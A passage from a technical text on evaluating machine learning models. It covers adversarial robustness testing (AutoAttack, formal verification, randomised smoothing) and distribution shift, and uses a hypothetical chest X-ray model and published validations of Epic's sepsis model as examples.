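Even an appropriate attack can fail if the tester picks a bad step size or stops too early. Croce and Hein (2020) designed AutoAttack to take these choices away from the tester. It combines four attacks, and the model counts as robust on an image only if all four fail to make it misclassify that image. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically and differ in how they measure error. The third looks for the smallest change that moves the image across the model's decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, changes random square patches and keeps the changes that bring the model closer to a mistake. It needs only the model's outputs, so a zero gradient does not stop it.

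Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to re-evaluate more than 50 published models. For all but one, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, often by more than ten percentage points. Those models are now old, but the result is still a good reason to distrust a robustness figure that comes only from a developer's own attack.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard that Croce and colleagues launched the same year, applies AutoAttack to models under fixed conditions, such as CIFAR-10 with an $L_\infty$ limit of 8/255. It accepts only models that AutoAttack can test properly, which excludes defences that rely on randomness or zero gradients. If someone finds a stronger attack on a listed model, the leaderboard can use the lower accuracy.

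In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues reported about 74% robust accuracy under these conditions, and *MeanSparse*, a paper from the same year, raised the best figure to about 75%. Bartoldson and colleagues also showed people altered images that had fooled their best network. They estimated that human performance would level off near 90%. Some altered images no longer matched their original labels, so a score of 100% may be neither achievable nor desirable.

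These figures are upper bounds. At the same limit, the standard network in the table above has a proved robust accuracy of only 35.49%. This suggests that a producer must currently choose between a network that resists known attacks well and one whose robustness it can prove, although the comparison involves different networks and so does not measure the gap between the bounds for any one model.

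AutoAttack also needs adapting for the X-ray model. One of its measures of error compares the highest score with the third highest, so it doesn't work with only two classes. The producer can replace this measure with the distance between the model's score and its threshold, and should report the change.

### How a proof works

ISO/IEC's 2023 standard on formal methods describes a proof in three steps. The producer writes the network as a mathematical model, states the requirement mathematically, and uses a formal method to check whether the model meets the requirement. The outcome is a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. An inconclusive result may only mean that the method was too imprecise or ran out of time, so it does not show that the network violates the requirement.

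The standard distinguishes local from global requirements. A local requirement covers inputs close to one test input, such as all rotations of a given picture by up to five degrees, and a proof of it does not extend to any other picture. A global requirement covers all possible inputs, and is easier to state when each input variable has its own meaning, as in a system for avoiding aircraft collisions. For the X-ray model, nobody can list the pixel values that make up a realistic chest image, so the producer will mostly have to prove local requirements, one image at a time.

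One type of formal method is a solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a list of conditions. For the small network, the conditions are the permitted ranges of $x_1$ and $x_2$, the network's equations, and an output of zero or less. If the solver finds values that satisfy them all, those values are a counterexample. If it shows that no such values exist, the network is robust on that input.

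ReLUs make this difficult because each one has two cases, depending on whether its input is positive. With 30 undecided ReLUs, there are up to $2^{30}$ combinations, or about a billion. Solvers avoid checking each one. NeuralSAT, one of the tools in the competition, combines this kind of search with estimates of the network's output. When a combination leads to a contradiction, the solver can record the reason and skip other combinations that would fail for the same reason.

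Abstract interpretation calculates with whole sets of inputs instead. In its simplest form, it uses intervals. For the small network, $x_1$ lies in $[0.9,\,1.1]$ and $x_2$ in $[-0.1,\,0.1]$. Then:

- $x_1-x_2$ lies between $0.9-0.1=0.8$ and $1.1+0.1=1.2$. Both ends are positive, so ReLU changes nothing and $h_1$ lies in $[0.8,\,1.2]$.
- $x_1+x_2$ lies between the same values, so $h_2$ also lies in $[0.8,\,1.2]$.
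- The output is at least $2\times0.8-1.2-0.5=-0.1$.

The lower bound is negative, so the method cannot rule out a failure. But the true minimum is 0.1, so no failure exists. The interval calculation combined the smallest $h_1$ with the largest $h_2$, which cannot occur together because the first requires $x_1=0.9$ and the second requires $x_1=1.1$.

The producer can resolve this by splitting the range of $x_1$ into three pieces. With $x_1$ in $[0.9,\,0.95]$, both $h_1$ and $h_2$ lie in $[0.8,\,1.05]$, so the output is at least $1.6-1.05-0.5=0.05$. The same calculation gives a lower bound of 0.1 for both $[0.95,\,1.0]$ and $[1.0,\,1.1]$. All three bounds are positive, which proves that the network flags every permitted input.

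A more precise kind of set, the zonotope, keeps track of how the values depend on one another. It writes the inputs as $x_1=1+0.1e_1$ and $x_2=0.1e_2$, where $e_1$ and $e_2$ can be anything from −1 to 1. Both ReLUs leave their inputs unchanged, so

$$\text{output}=2(1+0.1e_1-0.1e_2)-(1+0.1e_1+0.1e_2)-0.5=0.5+0.1e_1-0.3e_2$$

The minimum is $0.5-0.1-0.3=0.1$, which is exact and needs no splitting. PyRAT and CORA, two other competition tools, use zonotopes.

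Larger networks lose this exactness wherever a ReLU's input can be either positive or negative. If that input, $z$, ranges from −1 to 1, the method may have to replace the bent ReLU curve with the whole region between two straight lines. The upper line, $(z+1)/2$, allows an output of 0.5 at $z=0$, where the real output is 0. Over many layers, these excesses add up until the bounds are useless. The tool can then split the problem into two cases, $z\le0$ and $z\ge0$, because the ReLU is a straight line in each. This procedure, called branch and bound, eventually gives an answer for any ReLU network, but the time it takes can grow exponentially.

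### What verification tools can do at present

VNN-COMP, the annual competition for these tools, tests them on cloud computers of equal cost. A problem consists of a network, a requirement and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer costs 150. The main track in 2026 had 3,373 problems. Ladner and colleagues give these results for five of the 13 tools:

| Tool | Problems settled | Counterexamples | Proofs | Wrong or unsupported answers |
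|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1,182 | 1,982 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 1,161 | 1,947 | none listed |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 1,093 | 1,586 | none listed |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 998 | 1,639 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 1,007 | 544 | 14 |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, which also won in 2025, uses graphics processors to calculate linear bounds and combines them with branch and bound. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, runs PGD and then tries to calculate bounds tight enough for a proof without splitting the problem. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. A producer without specialist knowledge can therefore find most of the known failures on these problems with simple tools, but proofs depend much more on advanced software.

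The 94% of problems that α,β-CROWN settled doesn't measure its success rate on practical models, because people propose problems they expect to be informative for the tools, and participants vote on which ones enter the main track. The organisers also changed the selection from 2025 to 2026, so the difference between the two years' totals doesn't measure progress.

The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The largest, VGG-16, is an older image classifier used in 18 problems. Some of those problems allow only one pixel to change while others allow every pixel to change, so network size alone is a poor guide to how hard a problem is. Newer designs appear only in reduced form. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the designers of the vision transformer problems cut the networks to two or three layers, and the two resulting networks classify only about 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10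 images correctly. The number of inputs also matters. One of the larger image problems, based on TinyImageNet, has 9,408 input values, while an X-ray with a million pixels has over 100 times as many.

A proof can also be wrong because of errors in the program that produces it. Some are ordinary bugs. Agate gave 955 wrong or unsupported answers, and its developer attributes the poor result partly to a late mistake in the code that writes out counterexamples. Other errors come from rounding, because the mathematics assumes exact numbers while computers use a limited number of digits. The organisers therefore tightened their checks for 2026. They accept a counterexample as proof that another tool is wrong only if the input satisfies the original conditions exactly and a reference program reproduces the failure without any tolerance.

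Wrong proofs are harder to detect, since there is no failing input to inspect. To catch them, the organisers include problems with hidden counterexamples that PGD is unlikely to find. If a tool claims to have a proof for one of these problems, it has a bug. In the longer term, the organisers want tools to output proofs that an independent program can check. Until then, a producer can run two tools that use different methods and investigate any disagreement.

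The producer should also check what "verified" means for a given tool. SobolBox, for example, can report that a requirement holds after sampling the network's outputs and finding no violation. Its developer calls such answers high-confidence but unsound, meaning they can be wrong even if the software has no bugs.

### Randomised smoothing

Branch and bound requires access to the network's internal calculations and becomes slow as networks grow. Randomised smoothing avoids both problems by changing the classifier. The software makes many copies of an image, adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel of each copy, runs the network on all of them, and returns the most common answer. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) derived the guarantee that most later work uses, which applies to this smoothed classifier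 and not to the network inside it.

Suppose the network flags a share $p$ of all possible noisy copies of an image, with $p$ above one half. An attacker then changes the image by an $L_2$ distance of $r$. The noisy copies of the changed image overlap with those of the original, so the share that the network flags can fall only gradually as $r$ grows. The guarantee comes from calculating the fastest possible fall.

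The shift makes noisy copies that lie further along its direction more likely and copies on the other side less likely. The attacker would do best against a network that flags exactly the copies whose likelihood falls the most. Such a network has a flat decision boundary at right angles to the shift. It flags a copy if the noise along that direction is below some value $t$. Noise along any direction has a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, so

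$$\Phi(t/\sigma)=p\quad\Longrightarrow\quad t=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. After the shift, the boundary is closer by $r$, and the flagged share is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{t-r}{\sigma}\right)=\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac r\sigma\right)$$

This is above one half as long as the expression in brackets is positive. The answer therefore cannot change within the radius

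$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

No other network loses its majority faster, so the radius holds for all of them. With $\sigma=0.25$ and $p=0.99$, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is 2.326 and the radius is 0.58. If the attacker makes a change of size 0.3, the network will still flag at least 87% of the noisy copies.

The producer cannot calculate $p$ exactly, so it estimates $p$ from a sample. If the network flags all 688 noisy copies in the sample, the producer can say with 99.9% confidence that $p$ is at least 0.99, since $0.99^{688}$ is just under 0.001. The producer can then certify, with 99.9% confidence, that no change of $L_2$ size below 0.58 alters the smoothed classifier's answer on this image. The 0.1% is the risk that the sample was misleading, not the share of attacks that succeed.

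That confidence applies to one image. If the producer certifies 1,000 images this way, about one certificate could be wrong. To be 95% confident that all 1,000 certificates are correct, the producer can limit the risk of error to 0.005% per image, which requires 986 unanimous copies instead of 688.

The method needs only a network's outputs, so it works for networks of any size. Cohen and colleagues trained a classifier for ImageNet and certified 49% of test images as correctly classified at an $L_2$ radius of 0.5. Hospitals would need more computing time to get the guarantee, since every X-ray needs hundreds or thousands of runs. The method would probably also reduce sensitivity, because noise with a standard deviation of a quarter of the full brightness range could easily hide a faint lesion. Less noise gives a smaller radius. The certificate would no longer apply if a hospital saved time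 by running the network once on the clean image.

Producers can also estimate a safe distance without smoothing. ISO/IEC's 2025 draft mentions a method that samples how fast a network's output changes near an input and extrapolates to the fastest possible change. Since the sample may miss the point where the output changes fastest, the estimated distance can be too large. The draft recommends such methods for comparing models, but not as an absolute assessment of one model.

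### Whether a producer should care about the worst case in a small ball

The X-ray producer could object that nobody is attacking its model, and that natural differences between images look nothing like these tiny perturbations. For example, raising the brightness of a million-pixel X-ray by 2% of the full range changes each pixel by 0.02, so the $L_2$ size of the change is $0.02\times\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000}=20$, over 30 times the certified radius of 0.58. A slight tilt can change pixels at the edge of a rib by much more than 2/255. Both changes happen every day, and a certificate for a small ball doesn't cover either of them.

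Natural noise is also unlikely to point in the worst direction. If the model's score varies roughly linearly over a small region, a change of a given $L_2$ size has the greatest effect along the gradient, and a random change of the same size typically has only $1/\sqrt d$ of that effect, where $d$ is the number of pixels. With a million pixels, random noise would have to be about 1,000 times larger than the worst perturbation to change the score as much. A model can therefore have a robust accuracy near zero and still be reliable with a noisy detector. ISO/IEC's draft calls for perturbations that the system is "likely to encounter", and by that criterion many adversarial examples do not belong in the X-ray model's assessment.

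Insisting on proofs could harm patients. The CIFAR-10 networks with proofs at 8/255 classify only about 57% of unaltered images correctly, far below what ordinary networks achieve. If a provable X-ray model's sensitivity fell by even a small fraction of that gap, it would miss more ill patients than an attacker is likely to affect.

The objection is much weaker where someone gains from an error. The competition includes classifiers that detect malicious software. Malware writers have good reason to search for changes that get their programs past the filter, just as people search for ways to misuse a language model. An attacker picks the rare failure, so its low natural probability does not protect the model. The limit $\epsilon$ also describes attackers poorly, because a malware writer can make large changes as long as the program still works. A good result in the ball is therefore necessary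 for security but far from sufficient.

Proofs are also more useful when the inputs are few and have a clear meaning. ACAS Xu, a long-standing set of problems in VNN-COMP, consists of 45 small networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Each has five inputs that describe the state of two aircraft. The requirements cover whole ranges of those inputs, so a proof covers every combination within them, including those that no tester thought of. Another set, from Collins Aerospace, has networks that predict the remaining life of a mechanical component. Its requirements let between 2 and 16 sensor readings vary by 5% to 40%, which is closer to what a faulty sensor might do.

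For images, the producer can replace the ball with a set of natural changes. The exposure claim for the X-ray model left the values between the tested exposures unchecked. Lower exposure dims the image $x$ to $a\,x$, where the only unknown is $a$, which can be anywhere from 0.7 to 1. A verification tool can treat $a$ as an input, like $x_1$ in the small network, and try to prove that no value in that range changes the answer. The extra photon noise at low exposure would still need a separate test. The competition contains similar problems, such as a network that generates sheared versions of handwritten digits for the classifier to recognise.

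So far, though, the provable ranges can be very small. In a set of problems on indoor robots, the requirements cover camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre, which is less than the camera moves whenever the robot's motor runs.

Some natural changes fit inside the ball. When hospital software converts an X-ray to 8 bits per pixel, rounding alters each value by at most half a step. A certificate at an $L_\infty$ limit of 2/255 covers every pattern of such errors and leaves room for other small differences between archives. The producer can check whether each change on its list fits by measuring the most it alters any pixel.

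The producer of the X-ray model should test it on tilted images, different exposures and images from other hospitals before seeking a certificate for a small ball. A gradient search is also worth running, since it needs only the weights and the existing test set, and the altered images may reveal that the model depends on something irrelevant, such as the lettering in a corner. If the search finds failures with pixel changes close to the rounding error of the image files, the producer has a practical problem even without an attacker.

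## Testing on data from other places and times

When the X-ray producer simulates a tilted detector, the patients stay the same. At a new hospital, the machines, the patients, their other illnesses and the laboratory that confirms the diagnosis may all differ at once. Nobody can write a function that simulates all these differences together, so the producer needs real images from other hospitals and from later years.

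### Covariate, label and concept shift

The joint distribution $p(x,y)$ describes how often an input $x$ occurs together with a label $y$. It factorises in two ways:

$$p(x,y)=p(x)\,p(y\mid x)=p(y)\,p(x\mid y)$$

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) defines three kinds of distribution shift according to which of these factors changes.

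In covariate shift, $p(x)$ changes but $p(y\mid x)$ does not. Suppose a hospital lowers the exposure on all its machines to give patients less radiation. More of its images are now grainy, but a given image is as likely as before to come from a patient with tuberculosis. Hodge and colleagues list faulty sensors, unusual weather and use in another country among the causes of covariate shift.

In label shift, $p(y)$ changes and $p(x\mid y)$ does not. The X-ray model might move from a chest clinic, where 20% of patients have tuberculosis, to a screening site where 2% do, while the lungs of the ill look the same at both. (Hodge and colleagues illustrate label shift with a new class of object. For a model with two fixed labels, the change is in how common each one is.)

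In concept shift, $p(y\mid x)$ changes but $p(x)$ does not. For example, if the laboratory adopts a more sensitive test, some patients it would have cleared before will count as ill, even though their X-rays are the same.

Label shift also changes the probability of disease that a given image indicates. Suppose a faint shadow indicates a 50% chance of tuberculosis at the chest clinic. Before anyone sees the image, the odds of disease are 0.2/0.8 at the clinic and 0.02/0.98 at the screening site, about twelve times lower. The same shadow at the screening site therefore indicates a 7.5% chance.

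Real shifts usually combine more than one type. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study that tested a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, on more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients. Label shift alone could not have lowered the model's AUC, because AUC only compares patients who have sepsis with patients who don't. The patients within each of those groups must also have differed between hospitals, and the researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker people.

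### What a fall in prevalence does to the alarms

Even pure label shift can make a model much less useful. The invented figures for the X-ray model, per 1,000 patients, are:

| | 20% ill | 2% ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill and flagged | 180 | 18 |
| Not ill but flagged | 40 | 49 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 82% | 27% |
| Accuracy | 94% | 94.9% |

Sensitivity is 90% and specificity 95% in both columns. The share of alarms that are right, called the positive predictive value, also depends on the prevalence $\pi$:

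$$PPV=\frac{0.90\,\pi}{0.90\,\pi+0.05\,(1-\pi)}$$

At the chest clinic, a doctor follows up 1.2 alarms for each patient found. At the screening site, the doctor follows up 3.7. Nearly three in four alarms there are false, so staff may start to ignore them. A producer who had set a tolerance only for accuracy would record a small improvement at the screening site.

The producer can calculate this before release for any prevalence the boundary conditions allow, and can offer a higher threshold for screening. If that threshold gave 75% sensitivity and 99% specificity, about 60% of alarms would be correct, but the model would find 15 of the 20 ill patients instead of 18. The calculation probably overestimates the model's performance, because screening also finds people at an earlier stage of the disease, whose lesions are fainter. In that case $p(x\mid y)$ changes as well, and the producer needs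 new images to measure by how much.

### Why a random split hides the problem

Most producers split their data at random, so the same hospitals, machines and years appear in both the training and the test data. The test data then doesn't differ systematically from the training data. Worse, the model can score well by learning patterns that hold only at those hospitals.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on chest X-rays from two American institutions, the National Institutes of Health and Mount Sinai. Its AUC was 0.931 on held-out images from those institutions but 0.815 on images from Indiana University.

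About 34% of the Mount Sinai patients had pneumonia, compared with about 1% at the National Institutes of Health. A program that ranked patients only by institution would have reached an AUC of 0.861 on the mixed test set. Other networks in the study could identify the institution from the image in more than 99% of cases, so the pneumonia model could have used this shortcut. The shortcut would not help rank patients within a third hospital, or within any single hospital, because they all come from the same institution.

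If a patient had four X-rays, a random split by image will probably put some in the training data and others in the test data, so the model may also recognise the patient's ribs. Splitting by patient prevents this, but the model can still use the hospital shortcut.

### Holding out hospitals, devices and years

The producer keeps a whole environment out of training to imitate a future shift. With data from six hospitals, it can train on five, test on the sixth, and repeat this until each hospital has been the test site once. The six results show how much performance varies between hospitals, but each comes from a slightly different model, and the producer will usually release a seventh model trained on all the data.

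The boundary conditions determine what to hold out. If they allow new detector models, the producer should hold out the images from one detector model. If the product will stay on the market for years, the producer should train on older images and test on later ones. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) split patient records by time in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. They trained on records from January to May 2023 and tested on patients from March to August 2024, all from nine hospitals in one American health system. They detected no decline in performance during the test months, but less than six months is a short time to look for one.

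Data from a held-out hospital, like any other test data, becomes a less reliable test with repeated use. A producer that uses results from the sixth hospital to choose between versions of the model therefore needs a seventh for the final test.

WILDS, a benchmark that Koh, Sagawa and colleagues published in 2021, made this kind of test a routine part of research. It collected ten datasets with shifts that occur in practice, such as new hospitals, new camera locations and later years, and fixed how each was split into training and test data so that results were comparable. In its tumour dataset, networks are trained on tissue images from three hospitals, with a fourth hospital used for choosing settings and a fifth for the final test. Ordinary training gave 93.2% accuracy on new images from the three training hospitals, 84.9% at the fourth and 70.3% at the fifth. For animals photographed by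 automatic cameras, the F1 score, which accounts for both missed animals and false identifications, fell from 47.0 to 31.0 at new camera locations. Training methods designed to resist such shifts did not reliably do better than ordinary training.

WILDS consists of datasets chosen for their large gaps, so these figures show what can happen rather than what is typical. Accuracy on the tumour task at the fifth hospital also varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of about six percentage points, even though only the random starting values changed. A producer who retrains a model after the test, even on the same images, should therefore test it again.

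More recent evidence comes from products already in use, and some of it concerns the sepsis model discussed below.

### External validation and silent trials

In external validation, researchers test a finished model on data from an institution that played no part in its development. This is stricter than testing on a held-out hospital from the producer's own collection, because the producer chose which hospitals to collect from, cleaned all the data by the same rules, and often had the same specialists label it. An independent team will do some of this differently, as a customer would.

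Both methods usually rely on archived data, which is tidier than live data. In a live system, images can arrive late, files can lack the patient's age, and a value dated 9 a.m. may not reach the record until noon. In a silent trial, the model runs on live data at the hospital, and the software stores its outputs without showing them to anyone. Dutta and colleagues tested the sepsis model this way, with the model scoring every adult in the hospital every 15 minutes.

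Hiding the model's outputs from doctors also keeps the outputs from influencing the labels. Doctors who see an alarm may order tests they would otherwise have skipped and find more disease among the flagged patients, which makes the model look better. They may also treat a patient early enough to prevent the predicted illness, which makes a correct alarm look false.

A silent trial of the X-ray model would need 10,000 visitors to include 200 ill patients at a site where 2% are ill, which would take 200 days at 50 visitors a day. The producer also has to know which visitors were ill. The model would flag about 670 of them, and the laboratory could test them all. Of the 9,330 visitors it cleared, about 20 would have tuberculosis. If the laboratory tested a random tenth of the cleared visitors, it would find about two of those cases, far too few to estimate how many the model missed. The hospital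 must also decide beforehand what to do if a stored score suggests an illness that nobody has noticed. A silent trial can't show how staff will respond to the alarms, so it doesn't replace a trial in use.

### Correcting an estimate by reweighting

If the producer has no labelled data from the new hospital but knows how its patients differ, it can sometimes adjust the old result. Under covariate shift, the expected error at the new hospital equals a weighted average over the old data:

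$$R_{\text{new}}(f)=\mathbb E_{\text{old}}\bigl[w(x)\,\ell(f(x),y)\bigr],\qquad w(x)=\frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}$$

Cases that are more common at the new hospital count for more. This is called importance weighting.

In the invented test set, staff scanned 180 of the 200 ill patients on fixed machines and 20 on portable ones. The model detected the illness in 165 of the fixed scans (91.7%) and 15 of the portable scans (75%). Suppose that half the ill patients at a new hospital have portable scans. Each fixed scan then gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56, and each portable scan gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5. The estimated sensitivity is 0.5 × 91.7% + 0.5 × 75% ≈ 83.3%, down from 90% without the weights.

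The estimate is less certain than the original because 20 patients account for half of the total weight. A common measure of this is the effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, which is 72 here. The 200 weighted patients therefore give an estimate about as precise as 72 unweighted ones would, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 74% to 93%.

Under label shift, the weights depend on the label instead. When prevalence falls from 20% to 2%, each ill patient gets a weight of 0.02/0.2 = 0.1 and every other patient gets a weight of 0.98/0.8 = 1.225. The test set has 180 correct answers for ill patients and 760 for the others, so the weighted total is 18 + 931 = 949 per 1,000, the accuracy in the table above.

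Weighting cannot correct for kinds of images that are missing from the old data. If none of the test images came from detector D, $p_{\text{old}}(x)$ is zero for its images and the formula would divide by zero. Weighting also cannot correct for concept shift, because the old labels are then wrong for the new hospital, whatever weight they get. The correction for portable scans assumes that the model does equally well on portable scans at both hospitals. If the new hospital's bedside patients are sicker, this assumption fails, and the producer cannot detect the failure from the old data.

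For whole images, the producer cannot calculate $p(x)$ directly, but it can train a second model to tell the two hospitals' images apart and convert that model's probabilities into weights. When a network can identify the hospital almost every time, as in the pneumonia study, very few of the old images resemble the new ones, and the result depends mostly on a few images with extreme weights. Reweighting is therefore most reliable for a few recorded attributes, such as age or machine type. Other methods estimate performance without labelled data from the new site, but they rely on their own assumptions.

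### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems sells the software in which many American hospitals keep their patient records. In 2018 it released a model that uses those records to score each patient's risk of sepsis. Epic developed the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 from three sites, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026). Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

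In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published an external validation of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of them with sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63. At a score of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range, it raised alarms on 6,971 stays, of which 843 (12%) involved sepsis. It missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, about two thirds of the total.

According to Jercich, Epic replied that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and had left out the tuning that hospitals need to do first. Epic added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. A higher threshold would have meant fewer false alarms, but the model would have missed even more patients. The threshold has no effect on the AUC, so it can't explain the AUC of 0.63. Epic's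 point about tuning is stronger, but if it is right, a hospital could not expect the published figures from the model as delivered.

The timing of the model's input data seems to be part of the explanation. The first version used antibiotic orders as an input, and doctors order antibiotics once they already suspect an infection. Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors* (2024) describes a second study that examined this problem in 77,000 patients. When the researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time, as Becker's Hospital Review reports in *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny*. When they used only data recorded before patients met the criteria for sepsis, the figure was 62%. A test that includes late predictions can therefore produce a good AUC even if the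 model only identifies sepsis that doctors already know about.

The result also depended on the hospital. Patel and colleagues list AUCs from 0.54 to 0.72 for the nine hospitals in the study that Malcom describes. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83 across published external validations. Some settings could therefore match Epic's own figures, but those figures were a poor guide to how well the model would perform at another hospital.

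Epic began work on a new version in February 2021 and released it in August 2022, according to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review, although Dutta and colleagues date the release to November. The new version uses a different kind of model (an ensemble of decision trees) and an international definition of sepsis called Sepsis-3, and each hospital can retrain it on local records. Epic reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites.

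Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. They found the score at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases in each system, and compared the results there:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
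| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

This time the external results match or exceed the company's range at three of the four systems and fall just short at Michigan. The old version had AUCs between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same encounters, so the new version is an improvement. Comparing it with the 0.63 from 2021 would exaggerate that improvement, because the new study includes emergency visits, and many of those patients are plainly not very ill, which makes them easy to rank. Dutta and colleagues found an AUC of 0.89 over all encounters but only 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department.

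The thresholds vary more than the AUCs. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, possibly far fewer. A producer that validates a model by AUC alone can miss this problem.

Wong and colleagues also excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in the first hour without an available blood count, because Epic advises against using the model's scores in that situation. These patients made up 30.1% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, and the 60% sensitivity applies only to the rest. If the model gives no usable warning for the excluded patients, it catches about 42% of all sepsis cases there.

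The study also does not show how the untuned version performs, because every site had retrained the model on its own records. Each hospital was in effect using a different model, so the results support Epic's tuning procedure more than any one set of weights. The hospitals were also using the alarms in patient care, so the alarms may have influenced who received the cultures and antibiotics that define a sepsis case. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the switch, which makes a large effect less likely.

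The silent trial by Dutta and colleagues avoids the second problem. It covered 198,494 encounters and compared the same scores with three definitions of sepsis. The AUC was 0.85 under one definition, 0.89 under Sepsis-3 and 0.94 under another, although the model and patients were the same. Concept shift can change a result in this way, so an AUC for sepsis means little without the definition used. At the threshold that best balanced missed cases and false alarms under Sepsis-3, the model detected 82.4% of cases, but only 11.4% of its alarms were correct, mainly because just 2.9% of encounters involved sepsis.

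Epic has a separate model for children. It identified 36% of 189 sepsis cases among 166,943 emergency visits at eight New York sites, according to TechTarget's *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases*. Only 3% of its alarms were correct, and it did worse for Black children, for children under five and at smaller hospitals. The adult model's better results evidently don't extend to children. Wong and colleagues report that, as of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new adult version, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

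Models sometimes perform about as well in external validation as in their developer's own tests. Patel and colleagues also pooled the studies of Epic's other models. A score that predicts when a patient will deteriorate had an AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.80 in Epic's tests. A model that predicts the risk of death had an AUC of 0.76, compared with the 0.89 Epic had reported, but two of its three external studies covered only cancer patients. The third, on people aged 65 or over, found 0.82. Some of that gap probably comes from testing the model on a narrower group whose risk is harder to predict.

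### How often producers test at several sites

Epic's figures came from three sites, but many authorised medical devices have no public record of testing at more than one. *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu et al., 2021) examined 130 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration authorised between 2015 and 2020. For 93 of them, the public summary did not report an evaluation at more than one site. Only 41 summaries gave the number of sites, and in 12 of those it was one or two. The evaluations of 126 devices used only retrospective data.

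A larger review, *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker and colleagues, 2025), suggests that reporting remained limited. It found a clinical performance study in the public documents of 505 of 903 devices (56%), so at most 56% had a reported clinical study at several sites. Both reviews rely on public summaries, so some producers may have tested more widely and told only the regulator, but unpublished tests are of little use to a hospital choosing a product.

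### From a few sites to all future sites

Suppose the X-ray producer does test at several hospitals. It then has to infer from those hospitals how the model will do at others, and a large number of patients can give a false sense of precision. Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of the model's true sensitivity between hospitals, $k$ the number of hospitals, $n$ the number of ill patients at each, and $\sigma^2$ the variance of a single patient's result. The average sensitivity over the tested hospitals then has a squared standard error of

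$$\frac{\tau^2}{k}+\frac{\sigma^2}{kn}$$

Adding patients at each hospital reduces only the second term. Suppose $\tau$ is 5 percentage points (an invented figure). With three hospitals and 200 ill patients at each, the standard error is 3.1 points. Testing ten times as many ill patients at the same three hospitals lowers it only to 2.9, while spreading the original 600 over 30 hospitals, 20 at each, lowers it to 1.5.

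The first Epic model shows the same thing with real data. The largest of the nine hospitals contributed 233,875 encounters, and the interval for its AUC runs from 0.54 to 0.55. That is extremely precise, and useless as a forecast for the hospitals that scored 0.72. Patel and colleagues combine these nine hospitals with two University of Michigan studies and calculate a pooled AUC of 0.65, with an interval of 0.61 to 0.70. This interval describes the average hospital. A hospital that is about to buy the model needs a prediction interval, which also includes the spread between hospitals:

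$$\bar a\pm t\,s\sqrt{1+\frac1k}$$

For the nine hospitals, the mean $\bar a$ is 0.65, the standard deviation $s$ is 0.069 and the factor $t$ for 95% confidence is 2.31. The next hospital's AUC could be from about 0.49 to 0.82. With the same spread but only three hospitals, $t$ rises to 4.30 and the margin to 0.34 either way, so the range excludes almost no plausible AUC.

Counting passes gives a similar result. If the X-ray model meets its tolerance at all of $k$ hospitals chosen at random, the upper 95% confidence limit on the share of hospitals where it would fail is $1-0.05^{1/k}$. After five hospitals, that limit is 45%. To get it below 5%, the producer would need 59 hospitals without a failure.

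These formulas assume that the tested hospitals are a random sample of future customers, which they rarely are. Teaching hospitals with research staff are more likely to take part. Hospitals in one network also share equipment and procedures, so testing nine of them may provide less information than testing nine independent hospitals.

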